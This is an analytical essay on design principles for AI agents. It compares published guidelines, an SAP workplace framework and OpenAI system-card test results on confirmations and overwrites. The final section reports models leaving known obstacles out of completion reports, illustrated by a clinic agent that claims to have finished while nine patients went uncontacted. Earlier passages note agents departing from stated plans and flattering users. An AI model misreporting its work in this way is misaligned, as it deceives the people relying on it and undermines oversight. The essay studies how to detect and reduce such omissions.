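| Principle | How well it transfers | What changes with a language model |
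|---|---|---|
| 1. Expectations | As an aim | The team can't read the agent's abilities from a script and has to test them |
| 2. Human likeness | Well | Little, though fluent language seems human even without a face |
| 3. Relational framing | Well | A user may talk a task assistant into acting as a companion |
| 4. Shared control | As an aim | The team has to test what the agent does after an interruption |
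| 5. Intent | As an aim | The stated plan may differ from what the agent goes on to do |
| 6. Social cues | Well | Little, since the principle rests on how people react |
| 7. Initiative | Well | Little, since people still dislike needless interruptions |
| 8. Adaptation | As an aim | The team has to learn which signals affect the agent, and how quickly |
| 9. Memory | As an aim | The agent may write its own notes and get them wrong |
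| 10. Dependency | As an aim | Flattery can come from training, without anyone having written it |
| 11. Consistency | Poorly | Developers can't easily choose which errors the agent makes |
| 12. Shared repair | As an aim | The phrasing problems in the main study have become much rarer |
| 13. Failure types | As an aim | The agent fails in new ways that need a new ranking by cost |
| 14. Explanation and apology | Well | Little, though the explanation has to be true |

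Five of the 14 guidelines transfer well, mostly because they are based on how people respond to one another and to machines. Eight are still sensible aims, but designers have to learn something about the system before they know how to achieve them, so the two positions are compatible for these eight. For example, a clinic's patients will always need to know whether they are texting a machine that can cancel an appointment, but designers can only learn by testing how reliably it cancels the right one.

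The principle on consistency transfers worst. It rests on experiments, some of them in a collaborative game, in which people coped better with an agent whose errors followed a pattern. Suppose one booking agent always gets overnight trains wrong, which affects 5% of trips, and another makes mistakes at random on 1%. A traveller who knows about the overnight trains can check those and avoid every error, so the first agent is better for them despite its lower accuracy, but a traveller who doesn't know the pattern is better off with the second. Whether to put consistency ahead of accuracy therefore depends on how often each agent fails and whether users can learn the pattern, and a language model's errors may not follow a simple one.

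The main experiment on shared repair compared three ways of dealing with a conversational agent that didn't understand a user's wording. The agent could learn the user's phrasing, the user could learn the agent's, or both could adapt. People liked the shared approach best and adapting alone least. Current language models understand most ordinary phrasing, so designers now seldom face this problem. Users and agents still misunderstand each other about goals, and sharing the work of resolving these misunderstandings seems wise, but the experiment didn't test it.

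Transparency is the clearest example of why a designer needs to know about the technology. One of the supporting studies found that people understood an agent better when it communicated its plan in a structured form. A conventional planning program computes a plan and then carries it out, so users can rely on the displayed plan to know what comes next. A language model may write a plan and depart from it partway through, so the same display would satisfy the transparency principle but would not be safe to rely on.

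The team is less opposed to technical work than its claim suggests. It agrees that principles alone are insufficient and wants the principles to define what technical tests should measure. A test of shared control could record whether users can inspect, interrupt, override or redirect the agent. Engineers could then design agents to pass the test, but if an agent failed, they would still have to find out why.

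### What business users want from agents

Zhu's team worked mainly from published research. At the software company SAP, Paimann, Valarini and Juhl began *A Framework of User Experience Principles for Human-AI Agent Interaction in the Workplace* (2026) by asking people. The researchers argue that Microsoft validated its guidelines on consumer products, so nobody knows how well the guidelines suit companies.

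The researchers held an hour-long workshop in which people with experience of AI listed what would make an agent good to work with. Five AI experts sorted the results, and the researchers combined them with themes from earlier publications to produce eight principles. They then had people rank the principles in a paper survey and interviewed 12 professionals about their reasons. A companion paper, *Human-AI Agent Interaction in a Business Context* (Paimann, Valarini and Juhl, 2026), reports that 21 people took part in the workshop and 22 in the survey. It also reports that the literature review covered 28 research articles, though both papers list only seven publications.

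| Principle | Share placing it in their top three | A common demand |
|---|---|---|
| A human is always in control | 65% | The agent asks before any critical business decision (95%) |
| Reliable, safe and robust | 60% | Output is accurate (65%) |
| Data privacy and governance | 45% | Access depends on the user's role (85%) |
| Context-aware | 45% | The agent takes account of the user's role and permissions (95%) |
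| Transparent | 40% | Users can easily verify actions and output (75%) |
| Integrated with other software | 40% | One simple interface covers several programs (40%) |
| Collaborative partner | 15% | Users can add or remove specialised agents (95%) |

The eighth principle, that the agent should be responsive and intuitive, was the least popular. The percentages are approximate at best. The seven in the table total 310%, but all eight would total only 300% if everyone had chosen exactly three principles. With about 20 respondents, the difference between 45% and 40% is one person.

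The choice of respondents matters more than the arithmetic. They were developers, software architects, product owners and data scientists, who build software and may want different things from the accountants or receptionists who have to use it. The researchers work for SAP, which sells business software, and one of the framework's criteria is that an agent should have access to all of a company's applications, "including SAP and third-party". That criterion suits SAP, though the respondents may well want it too.

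The interviews are more useful than the ranking because they clarify what counts as a "critical decision". Interviewees gave examples such as spending above a set limit, choosing a supplier and making decisions that affect employees. They wanted to start and guide the work without supervising every step. People new to agents cared more about explanations, while experienced users preferred speed.

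Paimann and colleagues and Zhu's team produced surprisingly different lists. The workplace framework omits protection from unhealthy dependency, and Zhu's 14 principles omit data privacy. Some of this probably reflects the settings each team studied, since few people worry about becoming emotionally dependent on an agent that handles invoices. Both lists provide for stopping or overriding an agent, but neither has a rule about making its actions reversible, and that omission is harder to excuse. The clinic could stop its agent after 12 texts, but 12 patients would still have the wrong date. A ten-minute delay before each text goes out would cause little inconvenience and let the receptionist withdraw it.

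The framework is also based on what people say they want, and Paimann and colleagues acknowledge that real workplaces may bring complications. Their companion paper adds an online experiment with 107 people to measure how specific design features affect preferences. The experiment is a better test of what people would choose, but it doesn't show whether they would catch more of an agent's mistakes.

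### What developers build into the agent

A rule that agents must ask before making critical decisions works only if the agent can recognise which decisions are critical. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how the company handles this when a model operates a computer for someone. OpenAI sets a general policy on high-risk actions, and companies that build products on the model can add their own policies on when it must ask for confirmation. These companies write their policies in ordinary language, so a designer could draft them.

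In OpenAI's tests of these confirmations, the largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.98 out of 1 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 for other actions. If those scores held in everyday use, the model would mishandle confirmation for roughly one payment in 50. A team can prevent these errors without changing the model by leaving the final payment button to the user, so that the agent can't pay alone. Software can also enforce an interviewee's spending limit, because that only requires comparing two numbers. It can't so easily tell that moving a shift will affect an employee, so the product still depends on the model's judgement there.

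OpenAI also tests whether a model can finish a task without overwriting a user's changes, which the receptionist's phone call requires. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, slightly below its predecessor's 0.88. Both models scored 0.44 for avoiding overwrites while also completing the task correctly. OpenAI designed the test to be difficult, so such losses should be less common in ordinary work. A designer can still reduce the damage by keeping earlier versions of the calendar.

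OpenAI previously relied partly on extra cautionary prompts to prevent overwriting. For GPT-5.6, it trained the models to avoid overwriting so that they could work more independently. A team can't tell from a product's screen which method the product uses, and an instruction that one model needed may be unnecessary for the next.

OpenAI's developer documentation for *GPT-6.2* includes pages on steering a model mid-turn, automatic review, and safety in building agents. Mid-turn steering gives a product team one way to follow Zhu's principle on shared control. The team still has to decide when to show the user a "change course" button and what to do with the work already done.

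### When an agent leaves out what went wrong

Suppose the clinic's agent can't open the file with nine patients' phone numbers. It moves all 40 appointments, texts the other 31 patients and reports that it has finished rescheduling. The nine patients it didn't text then arrive at their original times, when the doctor is away.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which announced two models released in November 2026, reports omissions of this kind. In two tests, the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests. OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, now the name of its coding agent.

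Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's summary that the models were more likely to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work". "Known" means that the models had noticed the obstacles they left out. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for two models updated in October, both have a section called "Blocker Deception", so the company was already looking for this behaviour before the November release.

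An interface rule could partly fix this. The workplace framework already calls for completion reports and a log of the agent's activity. A designer could also require every report to have a section listing unfinished work and the reasons for it. The clinic's receptionist would then know where to look, and a blank section would at least be a definite claim that nothing was left unfinished. But if the model fills in the section, it can fail to mention the missing file there too.

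Software outside the model can reveal some obstacles that an agent fails to report. Each time the agent tries to open a file or run a search, the surrounding program can record whether the attempt succeeded. The interface could then display "Could not open the phone list." The clinic could also compare the number of appointments moved with the number of texts sent. If 40 appointments were moved but only 31 texts were sent, the clinic would see the problem immediately.

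A receptionist reading such a log may miss the failure that matters. An agent may make 300 attempts during a job, fail at 25 and get round 24 of those by trying something else, so the receptionist has to read 25 failures to find the important one. Other obstacles produce no error message, such as a phone list that opens normally but is two years old. The model has to identify such a problem as important and include it in its report, and no layout can guarantee that it will.

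OpenAI's added instructions influence that choice. An instruction such as "report anything that prevented you from finishing" would read much like one of Microsoft's 18 guidelines, except that the designer addresses it to the model. A team can put a well-written rule straight into a language model's prompt, which it could never do with a spam filter. The rule may still fail. OpenAI reported that the omissions fell substantially, not that they stopped, and a company that builds its own product on the same model can't assume that Codex's instructions will come with it.

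An ordinary inspection of the interface would not have revealed the problem either. An evaluator who saw a clear completion report would probably record that the agent had followed the principle on transparency. The evaluator could discover the omission only by knowing that the file was missing. A design team can test for such omissions by hiding a file before each of 30 trial runs and checking whether the report mentions that it is missing. Even if all 30 reports do, the true rate of omission could still be nearly 10%, and the team would have to repeat the trial when the model changes.
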